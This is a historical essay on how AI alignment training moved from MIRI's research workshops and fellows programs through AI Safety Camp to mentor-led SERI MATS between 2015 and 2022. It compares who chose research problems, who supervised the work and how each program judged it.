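# How alignment training moved from research workshops to mentor-led fellowships, 2015 to 2022

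## The programs, the years and the surviving record

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Between 2015 and 2022, a few short programs run by nonprofits, volunteers and a Stanford University initiative tried to turn mathematicians, programmers and students into alignment researchers. The programs differed most in where newcomers got their research problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, taught its own research agenda, which was a set of connected open problems and an account of why solving them would help, and then asked attendees for ideas. The first AI Safety Camps, in 2018, formed teams around participants' proposals. SERI MATS, which began in 2021, matched each newcomer with a mentor, an established researcher who usually also supplied the problem.

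Different people ran these programs, so the apparent shift over time from participants' ideas to mentors' ideas does not show one group changing its mind. The shift may also be less steady than it appears, because MIRI's events started from MIRI's own agenda.

### A field with few supervisors

In July 2015 Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had been working on alignment full-time twelve months earlier. Later estimates are higher, partly because of different counting methods. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the technical field had about 50 full-time equivalents in 2015, but it assumed that each organization had had its present-day number of staff since its founding. A reader who had been around in 2015 guessed 30 people at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The same analysis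 lists only four technical safety research organizations founded before 2016: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, DeepMind and a small company called GoodAI.

According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the AI safety work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. Spending in the field rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016.

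A book and a conference drew outsiders in. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Oxford institute, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines far more capable than people could arrive quickly, pursue goals at odds with human interests, and perhaps cause human extinction. From January 2 to 5, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, held a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organizing committee listed in the nonprofit's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. An open letter and a list of research priorities followed, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants.

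Soares called the conference the turning point, and later histories have tended to follow him. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which sorts 323 dated events in the field's history, uses the same phrase but credits it to Soares, so it adds little independent support. Better evidence comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was still deciding whether to fund the area. Its staff wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (August 2015) that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before the open letter, and that little of the existing work came from people with real expertise in machine learning.

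Money then grew faster than the supply of people who could direct research. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that 37 of the almost 300 groups that applied for the Musk-funded grants would share about $7 million. Yet at the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical group, with only seven research fellows. AI Impacts guessed that DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents and that OpenAI and Google Brain had around one. The best-known groups therefore had roughly a dozen people in total, many of them recent hires, and helping beginners took time from their own research.

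MIRI was the first to feel the shortage of researchers, with a research team of only three in mid-2015. After the Puerto Rico conference, it set up six summer workshops and a fellows program, which Soares said were meant to find more people "who can do MIRI-style AI alignment research." The earliest of these programs was therefore also a recruiting effort for one institute's approach.

### The organizations

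Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Around 2013 it gave up most of its public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its main subject became agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for an agent to reason, decide and trust itself. In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

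The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to *Center for Applied Rationality*, an entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. CFAR ran the summer fellows programs jointly with MIRI, and the two had people in common, including Critch, who became a MIRI research fellow in September 2015.

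AI Safety Camp began as a volunteer project. Linda Linsefors, a physicist looking for people to do safety research with, found fellow organizers at and after an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017. Five months later they held the first camp, in Gran Canaria. Some of its participants organized the second.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a collaboration of faculty and students concerned with dangers that could end civilization or the human species. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's program in science, technology and society, launched it in May 2020 with money from Open Philanthropy, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). Its four subjects were AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

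SERI MATS, now called MATS, grew out of that initiative. MATS is short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and the program calls its participants scholars. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced the program in December 2021, six weeks into a trial with Hubinger as the only mentor. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the early program, described it as two months of student research under a mentor's supervision.

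| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI |
| Summer 2015 | MIRI hosts six workshops and, with CFAR, the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program |
| Summer 2016 | MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute hold a three-week colloquium series; MIRI and CFAR run a two-week fellows program |
| April 2018 | First AI Safety Camp, Gran Canaria |
| October 2018 | Second AI Safety Camp, Prague |
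| August 2019 | Fifth annual MIRI Summer Fellows Program |
| May 2020 | Stanford launches SERI |
| Autumn 2021 | SERI MATS trial with one mentor |
| Summer 2022 | Second SERI MATS round, with six mentors named in advance |
| Winter 2022 | Next SERI MATS round, with 17 mentors named in advance |

The formats overlapped, since MIRI was still running its fellowship after AI Safety Camp had started. The subject matter also changed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* dates both the turn toward experiments on large neural networks and the decline of interest in agent foundations to 2020 and 2021, just before SERI MATS began.

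### Who chooses, who supervises, who judges

The programs can be compared by who chooses the research problem, who supervises the work and who judges it. Different people may fill these roles, which a label such as "mentor-led" obscures.

Participants in a research program can bring their own question, pick one from a list that somebody else drew up, or take the one they are given. Each scholar in the SERI MATS trial picked an existing piece of research from a set that Hubinger had put together, then rewrote and extended it. SERI's first undergraduate summer program, in 2020, had required applicants to write their own project proposal and find their own mentor, The Stanford Daily reported. That program shows that participants can have a mentor and still choose their own question, but it was not a direct forerunner of the alignment program, because its projects ranged over all of SERI's subjects,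 with climate change the most popular.

Supervision, meaning regular attention from someone who knows the subject well enough to notice a dead end, is the scarcest resource, and programs can ration it in different ways. AI Safety Camp had no teachers, but its teams could write to experienced advisers, whose time the organizers hoped to use sparingly. SERI MATS promised close work with one mentor. MIRI's summer programs brought attendees together with its research staff for days or weeks.

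Judging happens at admission, at the end of the program, and in decisions about who gets a job or further money. Judging was where SERI MATS mentors had the most power. For the summer 2022 round, each mentor wrote the questions for their own applicants, and funding beyond the program was at the mentors' discretion, according to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). MIRI judged as an employer, and in its review of the year, MIRI (2016) credited the 2015 workshops and fellowship with leading directly to two job offers, one to Scott Garrabrant, who joined the staff that December. The organizers of the first AI Safety Camp interviewed applicants themselves but looked to the research community to judge the work, hoping for draft papers it would find promising.

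### What each kind of evidence can show

Announcements and schedules are the firmest evidence of intent because organizers wrote them before they knew how the programs would turn out. *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) shows that MIRI meant its fellowship to help new researchers contribute to the institute's technical agenda. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) offers a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety," along with days of joint research on open questions. But programs did not always go as planned. The first AI Safety Camp's organizers expected expert advisers to help refine the participants' proposals, but many senior researchers answered slowly, and teams had to look for advisers themselves.

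Organizers' arguments explain why a program took the form it did. The fullest early example is the "theory of change" in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, an account of how the program's activities should lead to its goals. The organizers considered mentor time the limiting constraint and generally preferred that scholars spend their first months on the mentor's agenda rather than their own. Nearly every paragraph of the argument opens with "We believe." The post is good evidence of what the organizers thought in April 2022 but weak evidence that they were right, since the program had completed one small trial and the post was recruiting applicants.

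First-hand reports can show what schedules leave out, such as who talked a team out of an idea or how often a mentor turned up. They are more likely to come from people who stayed in the field, who have reasons to describe how they got there, than from people who were bored or discouraged, most of whom left. A single frank account can establish that a problem occurred, but not how common it was.

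The numbers come from surveys and career tracking, and the hardest problem in interpreting them is that a program that selects motivated people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. The important measure is how many counterfactual researchers a program produced, meaning people who do alignment research and would not have done so otherwise. The organizers of the first AI Safety Camp could point to at least two participants who had changed their career plans toward AI safety, but they added that many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds beforehand. Counting everyone who later worked in the field would therefore have overstated the camp's effect.

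Research output is public and dated, so anyone can check it, but it appears slowly. MIRI listed results from 2015 that were published only in 2016 or had not appeared at all, so a count taken soon after a program misses much of its output. An author list also seldom shows whose idea a paper was, which makes it hard to compare participants' problems with mentors' problems. In 2018, according to Timelines Wiki, MIRI adopted a policy of keeping much of its research private by default. Fellows who joined its staff after that may have done work that outsiders cannot count, whereas SERI MATS encouraged scholars to publish from the first round on, so publication counts will tend to favor SERI MATS.

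Most of the record comes from organizers or alumni, and sources that appear to be outsiders often have ties too. Open Philanthropy was an outsider in August 2015, but it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. By June 2022 it had also given SERI more than $1.5 million, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. AI Impacts received donations through MIRI. The Stanford Daily's reporter had no evident stake, but covered SERI's launch, more than a year before the alignment program existed. These ties don't make the accounts false, and insiders often knew things no one else could. Some were also blunt about their own mistakes, and those admissions deserve more trust than their claims of success.

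No program is known to have compared the formats by assigning some applicants to their own research questions and similar applicants to a mentor's, then following both groups. Comparing one program with another is a poor substitute because too much else differed. The 2016 MIRI fellowship lasted two weeks. The 2022 summer round of SERI MATS ran from June to September and offered $22,000 in grants to those who finished, which alone could have changed who applied and how much they produced. Scholars in 2022 also had more places to go afterward because the field was much larger. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 full-time equivalents worked in technical research that year. If the 2022 scholars did better than MIRI's fellows, how research questions were chosen is only one of several possible reasons.

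## MIRI's workshops and Summer Fellows Program in their own documents

MIRI's fellowship for newcomers grew out of its research workshops, where outside mathematicians spent a week or more on problems MIRI had picked. At the first workshop, in November 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky and three guests worked on an old problem in logic. A formal language that can describe which of its own sentences are true runs into contradictions like "this sentence is false." MIRI reported that the four avoided many of these paradoxes by assigning probabilities to statements instead of classifying them as true or false.

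MIRI held five more workshops in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the institute before Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the workshops were meant to find researchers to hire, expose others to MIRI's agenda, and make progress on open problems. He did not list teaching newcomers to find their own problems as an aim.

### The research workshops

The April 2013 workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, only five of whom stayed throughout. MIRI tried as many problems and people as it could, to find out quickly which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute later. The other four workshops each lasted a week, with 8 to 13 participants and a narrower focus. MIRI invited some people directly and took applications from others with "a strong mathematics background," as MIRI (2013) put it in the call for the September workshop. It received 227 serious applications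 between June and December and judged 60 of the applicants promising, 23 of whom attended a workshop before the year ended.

Most of the work was on reflective reasoning and logical uncertainty. Reflective reasoning is a system's reasoning about itself, or about another system that reasons in the same way. An AI that designed its own successor would need to reason this way to check that the successor was safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies, roughly, that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that relied on proof therefore could not give blanket approval to a successor with the same rules of proof. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

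Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical statements that a reasoner could settle in principle but has not yet settled. Benya Fallenstein gave an example in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013). Suppose a reasoner has evidence that a property holds for exactly 90 percent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100. If it cannot check a particular enormous number in that range, it should be about 90 percent confident that the number has the property. Abram Demski's method for assigning such probabilities, the best at the time, failed this test.

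MIRI decided what everyone would work on by opening each workshop with a day or two of tutorials on its open problems, but the guests often supplied the methods. The three lines of work that advanced most in April built on ideas from Christiano, Patrick LaVictoire and Fallenstein, none of whom was on MIRI's full-time staff. LaVictoire's work showed how programs that can read each other's source code could cooperate by proving things about each other's behavior.

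At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, participants wrote up their results during the week and in the days after it, in what Fallenstein called "quick and somewhat dirty form," because results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts. They produced seven short technical reports, and MIRI credited each to one author. Yudkowsky, MIRI's only full-time researcher, wrote just one, Fallenstein wrote three, and other guests wrote the remaining three.

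Muehlhauser's verdict on the year was mixed. First-time attendees rated how happy they were to have come at a median of 8.5 out of 10, and MIRI expected to hire two of the year's participants. But less independent research followed than he had hoped. The participants were nearly all under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser also believed that people did more useful work when they thought of a problem as part of alignment. He argued that someone writing for a mathematics journal could spend all day on a problem very close to MIRI's interests and still produce nothing of value to MIRI.

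If Muehlhauser was right, a program should teach the agenda before asking for ideas, as MIRI did from then on. But his evidence was thin, because the people who thought of their work as alignment research were also those closest to MIRI, and MIRI was deciding what counted as progress.

### Local groups and introductory workshops

People elsewhere soon began to copy the workshops. Scott Garrabrant announced one in *Southern California FAI Workshop* (2014), and dropped the name "Mini-MIRI Workshop" after a reader pointed out that MIRI had no part in it. MIRI suggested calling such events MIRIx, after the independently organized TEDx talks, and offered to reimburse the organizers' expenses. At a MIRIx workshop, a few friends might read MIRI's papers over snacks, or a group might spend several days on one problem. MIRI hoped the groups would get more people thinking about AI safety and help it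 find researchers to invite to its own workshops or hire. It sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, and its directory eventually listed 15 groups, including ones in Los Angeles, Zagreb and Kagoshima.

The local organizers ran their own meetings, but the questions they discussed could still come from MIRI. Sam Eisenstat's *MIRIxUW workshop report*, from February 2015, describes a four-person meeting that discussed three papers on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski. A week later, in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, he proposed checking which methods met which requirements, and pointed the group to eight requirements in a new overview by Soares and Fallenstein.

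Garrabrant and Eisenstat both went to Berkeley in May 2015 for the first of MIRI's six introductory workshops. Each workshop lasted three days and covered one topic from the agenda. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty, and one on Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it therefore cannot predict in detail. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the same four MIRI people (Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky) attended all six, with five to seven guests each time. Newcomers got a great deal of attention, and the workshops took up 18 days of those four people's summer.

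The May workshop is an example of a guest's idea growing out of MIRI's problem. MIRI's decision theory deals with agents that are computer programs, whose choices other agents may be able to predict by reading the code. To choose well, such a program has to consider what would happen if it gave a different output. But its output is a mathematical fact, and it is unclear what it means to suppose that a mathematical fact were different. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture that tied the answer to the lengths of proofs, and Eisenstat showed that both the original and a revised version were false. In *2015 in Review*, Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote that the institute explored and ultimately rejected some approaches of this kind.

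Over the next three years MIRI's workshops covered more topics. In August 2016 it began a series of weekend workshops on machine learning. Participants at a November 2017 workshop looked for common ground between MIRI's agenda and Christiano's, which by then was a separate research program. The last workshop on MIRI's list, in July 2018, brought together interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

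### The Summer Fellows Program

CFAR's organizers called the first fellowship, held in July 2015, a last-minute idea and considered waiting a year. They decided to run it only if they could find at least 14 good participants, and confirmed the program only after applications had come in. A prospective applicant objected that most people had already made summer plans. The organizers agreed that this was a drawback but said mathematicians had become easier to interest now that AI risk was a respectable subject. They set no formal prerequisites and expected participants with different strengths to teach one another.

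MIRI and CFAR ran the program every summer through 2019. The table gives the four editions for which they published the most detail.

| Year | Length | Participants | Research content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Three weeks | At least 14 planned | Training for technical research on alignment |
| 2016 | 16 days | 14 | Two-day course on MIRI's agenda, three days of joint research |
| 2018 | 18 days | 20 to 24 planned | Short courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory; research practice with MIRI staff; a writing day |
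| 2019 | Two weeks | 31 | Overview of MIRI's perspective, several days of joint research, talks by visitors, a writing day |

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* gives the fullest timetable. The 14 attendees ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat and, after a day's rest, took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda. They then spent three days working together on research topics, which MIRI compared to one of its research workshops. After another day off, they used the last three days to practice forecasting, talk one-on-one with MIRI researchers, discuss how to think about security, and plan future research.

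The attendees had three days of joint research in a program of more than two weeks, after the course on what MIRI thought worth studying. MIRI's stated priorities were problem-solving skills, mathematical intuition and a crash course in its current projects. Three days is enough time to try an approach to a problem and see how experienced people react, but not to find out whether one's own research question is any good.

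MIRI had just run a much looser event for established researchers, a 22-day colloquium series with the Future of Humanity Institute. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came and went for talks and weekend workshops. Attendees liked it but said it needed more structure, and MIRI concluded that future events should be shorter and more focused.

By 2018 the fellowship had a new name, and the announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, promised to teach four skills: CFAR's reasoning techniques, clear thinking about philosophical puzzles in AI, technical forecasting, and doing alignment research while watching one's own habits of thought. The research training still centered on MIRI's topics, with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. MIRI staff interviewed the finalists.

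The 2019 organizers changed the list. According to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019), participants would work on:

- understanding and correcting for their own biases and blind spots
- "deconfusion," which included noticing where an argument about AI does not actually hold together
- knowing the main disagreements among leaders in the field, and why different questions look urgent under different assumptions
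- "generative research skill," which meant making real progress on alignment questions while examining and improving one's own methods

The organizers wanted to produce thinkers who could "locate a good question, sniff out promising threads" and work well with other researchers. The program now taught fellows how to choose a question, and according to CFAR's *August Newsletter*, they learned to follow their own tastes, interests and confusions at least "some of the time." Christiano and Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI's staff by then, also came to speak about two research agendas from outside the institute.

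The words "some of the time" are important because MIRI still chose the subject area. It introduced the field from its own perspective, and one organizer said the program was meant more for people interested in problems of embedded agency, MIRI's newer name for the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. The term covered most of the older agenda. Participants looked for their own approaches within that area. MIRI researchers worked beside them and met them individually, but the published plans did not include a supervisor for anyone who would stay with a project after the program ended.

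### The writing days

Attendees had the most freedom on the writing days. On July 10, 2018, near the end of that year's program, everyone had a full day to write up ideas they had been thinking about and post them on the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for researchers. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts. One attendee posted a piece on problems with utility functions, then tried again to explain it in a second post later that day. Linda Linsefors, who had helped run the first AI Safety Camp three months earlier, wrote three posts.

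The attendees chose their own subjects, but MIRI's influence is easy to see. About half of the 28 titles concern probability, decision theory, utility functions or counterfactual reasoning. Not all the writers were newcomers. Garrabrant and Demski, both on MIRI's staff, wrote posts, as did Daniel Filan of CHAI, who had come to discuss alignment problems with the attendees (CHAI, 2018). Filan's post was about making machine learning systems understandable from their internal workings, a subject well outside MIRI's usual mathematics.

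The organizers held another writing day on August 22, 2019. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists 32 posts besides the opening announcement, at least four of them by MIRI staff. The subjects were more varied this time. John Wentworth wrote about markets and logical induction, MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive lead even if the technology advanced gradually, and in another post described how agents might rush to make commitments before their rivals did. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* highlighted all three posts, although Kokotajlo's argument about AI projects was closer to strategy than to mathematics. Some writing-day authors later became mentors.

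On the writing days, as in the December 2013 experiment, people wrote quickly and published rough work. In 2013 the participants were recording the results of a week of joint research, whereas in 2018 and 2019 the writing was itself the exercise. CFAR described blogging as a tool for developing research ideas. A beginner had to turn a vague thought into something a stranger could criticize, and all but two of the 2018 posts drew at least one comment. MIRI also did not need to find a supervisor for each idea. But the writing days could not show whether an idea would survive months of work, and the organizers scheduled no follow-up for the promising ones.

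### Hires

MIRI measured the fellowship partly by the people it recruited, but its accounts of 2015 differ slightly. In September 2015, MIRI (2015) said it would hire Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász as a result of its fundraiser and "summer workshop series." Bourgon, reviewing the year, gave the fellowship part of the credit. In its 2016 recap, MIRI attributed one full-time and two part-time researchers to the 2015 fellowship alone, without naming them. Three recruits would be a lot for a group not much bigger than the planned minimum of 14.

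Both named recruits, however, already knew the subject before the 2015 events. Bárász had been one of the four people at the November 2012 workshop and had come back in 2013 and 2014. Garrabrant had been organizing his own workshop a year before he attended MIRI's. The 2015 events may well have led MIRI to make the offers, but neither man is a clear case of someone who would not have become an alignment researcher otherwise.

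The older research workshops have at least as good a record. Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire and Critch had all attended one in 2013, and all four had joined MIRI by September 2015. Most of them were already stronger mathematicians than a program without prerequisites could expect to attract, which is a reason not to credit the workshops with all of their later success.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists and the end of the program

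In 2018 MIRI and CFAR started a second course, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which MIRI (2018) introduced as an "engineer-oriented workshop series." Like the fellowship, AIRCS combined rationality training with AI safety, but it leaned toward computer science instead of mathematics. Each workshop lasted five days instead of two weeks, which left participants much less room to develop their own research. AIRCS ran about once every two months, while the fellowship was annual, so it could reach several new groups of people a year. In total it ran for around 30 days a year, about twice as many as the fellowship.

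The 2019 fellowship appears to have been the last. CFAR never updated its application page, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019*, for a later year, and neither CFAR nor MIRI is known to have publicly explained why the program stopped. Disappointment with the program is an unlikely reason, because MIRI called the 2019 fellowship "very successful" and it had more participants than the organizers had planned for in 2018.

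The pandemic would have made a residential retreat very hard to hold in the summer of 2020, but it does not explain why the program did not return later. Staff time may have been part of the reason. CFAR (2019) reported that AIRCS had taken about a third of CFAR's staff time since 2018. An organizer replying to a reader of *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open* (2018) had also named staff availability as one of the constraints on that year's dates. Still, the two programs had run side by side for two summers.

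MIRI's changes of strategy fit the dates less well. Despite its 2018 policy of keeping research private, MIRI gave the fellows a day to publish their ideas the following summer. It moved away from technical research only in 2024, after several summers without a fellowship.

MIRI eventually returned to the format, this time with more supervision and a focus on AI governance. In December 2025, yams, peterbarnett and colleagues (2025) announced an eight-week fellowship. Fellows would spend the first week choosing a project from the staff's list or designing one related to the team's agenda, then work on it for seven weeks under the team's guidance. Finding people to hire was again one of the main goals.

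## AI Safety Camp, from participants' proposals to mentors' problems

The volunteers who started AI Safety Camp had no research agenda to teach. Unlike MIRI's fellows, the camp's participants proposed topics from the start. Four years later the camp was recruiting people to work on problems mentors had picked, and in 2023 it changed formats again. Because the camp tried all of these formats, its history is a better guide to why organizers moved away from participants' ideas than a comparison between MIRI and SERI MATS.

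### A search for colleagues

Linda Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had been studying AI safety online for about a year when she went to the November 2017 conference in London to find research partners. She and Remmelt Ellen wrote in the organizers' report on the first camp that she was looking for a "multiplayer solution" that would also help others in her position. After trying out ideas on people in the corridors, she had a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to do research together.

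Tom McGrath, a doctoral student in mathematics, overheard her describing the plan and joined. She met Ellen, who managed operations for a Dutch effective altruism group, while couchsurfing. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the project through its Facebook group, and the core team was complete within a week. Most of the organizers were trying to enter the field themselves, so they could not hand out research problems or supervise several teams.

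In February 2018 the organizers published a plan, AI Safety Research Camp. They would test the format with a small trial in Gran Canaria in April, then run the main program online for several months and end it with a two-week camp in July or August. They booked a 12-person apartment for the trial, but 32 people applied, most of them strong candidates. So they booked a whole hostel instead and held the full camp in April, which left them three months less to prepare. They later blamed the rush for costly mistakes, such as spending too little time comparing venues.

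### What participants could propose

Advisers were to help participants narrow each proposal to a question that a team could answer in the time available. The organizers thought the choice of projects was one of the likeliest points of failure. They expected most projects to be:

- tractable enough for quick progress, and not open-ended
- close to current work, such as the questions for further research in recent papers
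- easy to divide among several people

The organizers acknowledged that these conditions favored extensions of existing research over new approaches. They accepted the tradeoff because one of their aims was to create new researchers, who could take bigger risks later.

Their plan described an imagined successful project. Several applicants interested in interruptibility, the problem of building AI systems that people can safely stop, decide to test solutions on "gridworlds," simple simulated environments that DeepMind had recently published for safety research. Advisers pick out the most promising ideas and point out fatal flaws in others, a DeepMind engineer offers tips, and a workshop at a major machine learning conference accepts the team's paper. The participants propose the project, but established researchers have already defined the problem and built the test, and they also influence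 which ideas the team pursues. A participant's proposal could therefore be much closer to a mentor's problem than the term suggests.

The organizers planned to ask each adviser for one or two sessions of several hours to comment on proposals, and for about as much time at the end to comment on draft papers. They did not want advisers to act like doctoral supervisors, and hoped this limited role would make participants more independent. Informal inquiries had also suggested that few experts would commit to anything longer.

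### Ten days in Gran Canaria

The organizers invited every applicant to an interview and accepted 25 people, four of whom could not come. The remaining 21 listed the topics they wanted to work on and, after a series of calls, formed five teams around the most popular ones. If each topic started with one person, 16 of the 21 participants worked on someone else's idea.

The teams prepared online for about six weeks so they would not have to spend the camp reading papers. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute.

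The participants then spent ten days together in April. They did research on most days and presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth. Two people who had mentored at CFAR workshops were there to help with personal and team problems, but not with the research. On the fifth and sixth days the organizers ran sessions in which teams looked for whatever was holding them back and participants talked through their research in pairs. A few people found these sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions interrupted the research, and the organizers recommended that future camps make them optional and hold them in the evening.

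The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per attendee, not counting some items the organizers paid for themselves. MIRI contributed €3,223, and the rest came from the Centre for Effective Altruism and three individual donors. Participants chose the topics at the camp, while MIRI was also running a fellowship built around its own agenda.

The organizers wanted participants in the full camp to write at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising, and at least three participants to get funding or a research job in AI safety or strategy within a year. In June 2018, Linsefors and Ellen reported that one team was writing a paper. Another had written a blog post and was submitting its code to DeepMind's gridworlds collection. A team working on bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited time and computing power should reason, had received money from the alignment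 researcher Paul Christiano to continue. In a later funding appeal, AI Safety Camp said the grant was $30,000.

The organizers said they had met the target for funding and jobs in less than a month, though meeting it seems to have depended on Christiano's grant to a single team. They thought it was too soon to judge the papers. At least two participants had changed their career plans, and eight others reported more motivation or confidence in doing research.

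### Confusing teams and late advisers

One of the two main faults the organizers named in the format was the way they had formed teams. They tried to settle people, topics and teams all at once, rather than admitting people first and building teams around them, or choosing topics first and admitting people who suited them. They accepted applicants only on the condition that they find a team, which left people unsure whether they could take part. The organizers thought the process worked "okay," but it was hard to follow. A five-person team studying irrationality also split in two because one of its topics was too small for five people, and the organizers recommended a limit of four.

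The other fault was the way the organizers had recruited advisers, without ever having time to work out a strategy. Senior researchers were slow to reply, and letting participants choose the topics made the delays harder to plan around. If the organizers waited until they knew the topics, they could write to the right specialists, but the replies might come too late. If they wrote earlier, they would have to approach many busy people whose expertise might turn out to be irrelevant. The teams had only about six weeks to prepare, so even a two-week wait could use up much of the time when advice was most useful.

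Starting earlier would help the next organizers, but as long as the topics depended on who attended, nobody could know far in advance which experts the camp would need. A program that recruits experts first and asks them for problems avoids this difficulty, because the organizers learn the topic when the expert agrees to take part.

### The camps from late 2018 to 2021

Most of the original organizers were exhausted after Gran Canaria, and the participants who took over ran the second camp with a Czech effective altruism group. This time, teams of three to five prepared online for seven weeks before spending ten days together in October 2018. They could aim for a long blog post or a code repository instead of a paper.

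The new organizers still had trouble with topics. Twenty-one people filled out an AI Safety Camp feedback form that is almost certainly from this camp, since it mentions both Prague and the first camp. On average, they rated the camp 4.76 out of 5 and the decision to divide people into teams 4.62, but they rated the process of generating research topics only 3.19, lower than the food, the lodging and the preparation phase.

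Their comments help explain the low score. One person wrote that many topics only described an interesting area, and that teams should have to state a research question before anyone joined. Another suggested avoiding teams in which nobody had proposed the topic. A participant on a team of people with leftover preferences found it very difficult to work without a shared interest. These are individual complaints from people who mostly loved the camp, but they show that a participant-led format could leave some participants with a question that neither they nor an expert had chosen.

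Expert help was uneven too. One team received detailed comments from three advisers, but a participant elsewhere had expected more support from senior researchers because of what the organizers said in the admission interview.

In these early years the organizers also considered evaluating participants so that they could recommend the best ones to senior researchers, but decided against it. They feared participants would feel watched and start competing to show off their work, and they doubted they could fairly judge such different projects.

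The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, listed a $41,000 grant to AI Safety Camp in *August 2019* (2019).

Another program, the AI Safety Research Program, ran from October 2019 to March 2020 and brought in experts before participants had settled on their research questions. According to the program's *AISRP 2019*, 44 people applied, each of whom had to write a research proposal, and the organizers accepted 20. The participants commented on one another's ideas for two weeks and then met for five days near Oxford, where ten senior researchers gave talks and discussed the proposals with them. The participants formed six teams only at the end of this workshop. They refined their proposals for two weeks, worked remotely for ten more, and met again for an eight-day retreat near Prague, where each team drafted a technical report.

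This design let participants keep their own questions and avoided the camp's timing problem, because the experts could comment on a wide range of ideas before anyone had settled on one. It also took a lot of the experts' time. There was one researcher for every two participants, though some of the ten came for only part of the workshop, and that ratio would have been hard to maintain in a larger program.

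AI Safety Camp continued to have teams choose a topic before they contacted a mentor. In 2022 Ellen, by then the camp's program coordinator, described how this format had become harder to run. Participants in the first camp, in 2018, already knew a good deal about AI safety research and had connections in the field. Later camps admitted people who had spent less time thinking about which problems to work on, so they needed more help choosing a question. Most of the help still came after a team had chosen its topic, when it could usually contact someone on a list of willing mentors. The organizers managed to connect at most a few teams per camp with a suitable mentor.

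The fifth camp, in 2021, took place online over four months. AI Safety Camp still presented it as a chance for participants to "discuss and decide on a concrete research proposal" before they began intensive work together. Six teams formed, and one looked at whether neural networks would be easier to understand if their parts were more separate.

### Mentors' problems in the sixth camp

For the next camp, held online from January to May 2022, the organizers reversed the order by having mentors supply a list of open problems first. People then applied to work on one of them. In *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!*, Adam Shimi (2021) wrote that the mentors would also supervise the work. The mentors included Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Daniel Kokotajlo and Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong had commented on proposals for the Gran Canaria camp, and Wentworth and Kokotajlo had posted their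 own ideas at MIRI's writing day in 2019.

Participants would work for about an hour on normal weekdays and seven hours a day during weekend sprints. They would also attend talks and discussions about basic ideas in the field, how alignment research works, and how to find jobs and funding. The new camp took on more of the teaching than the first, whose organizers had stressed that it was not a summer school and that participants should arrive with the knowledge they needed.

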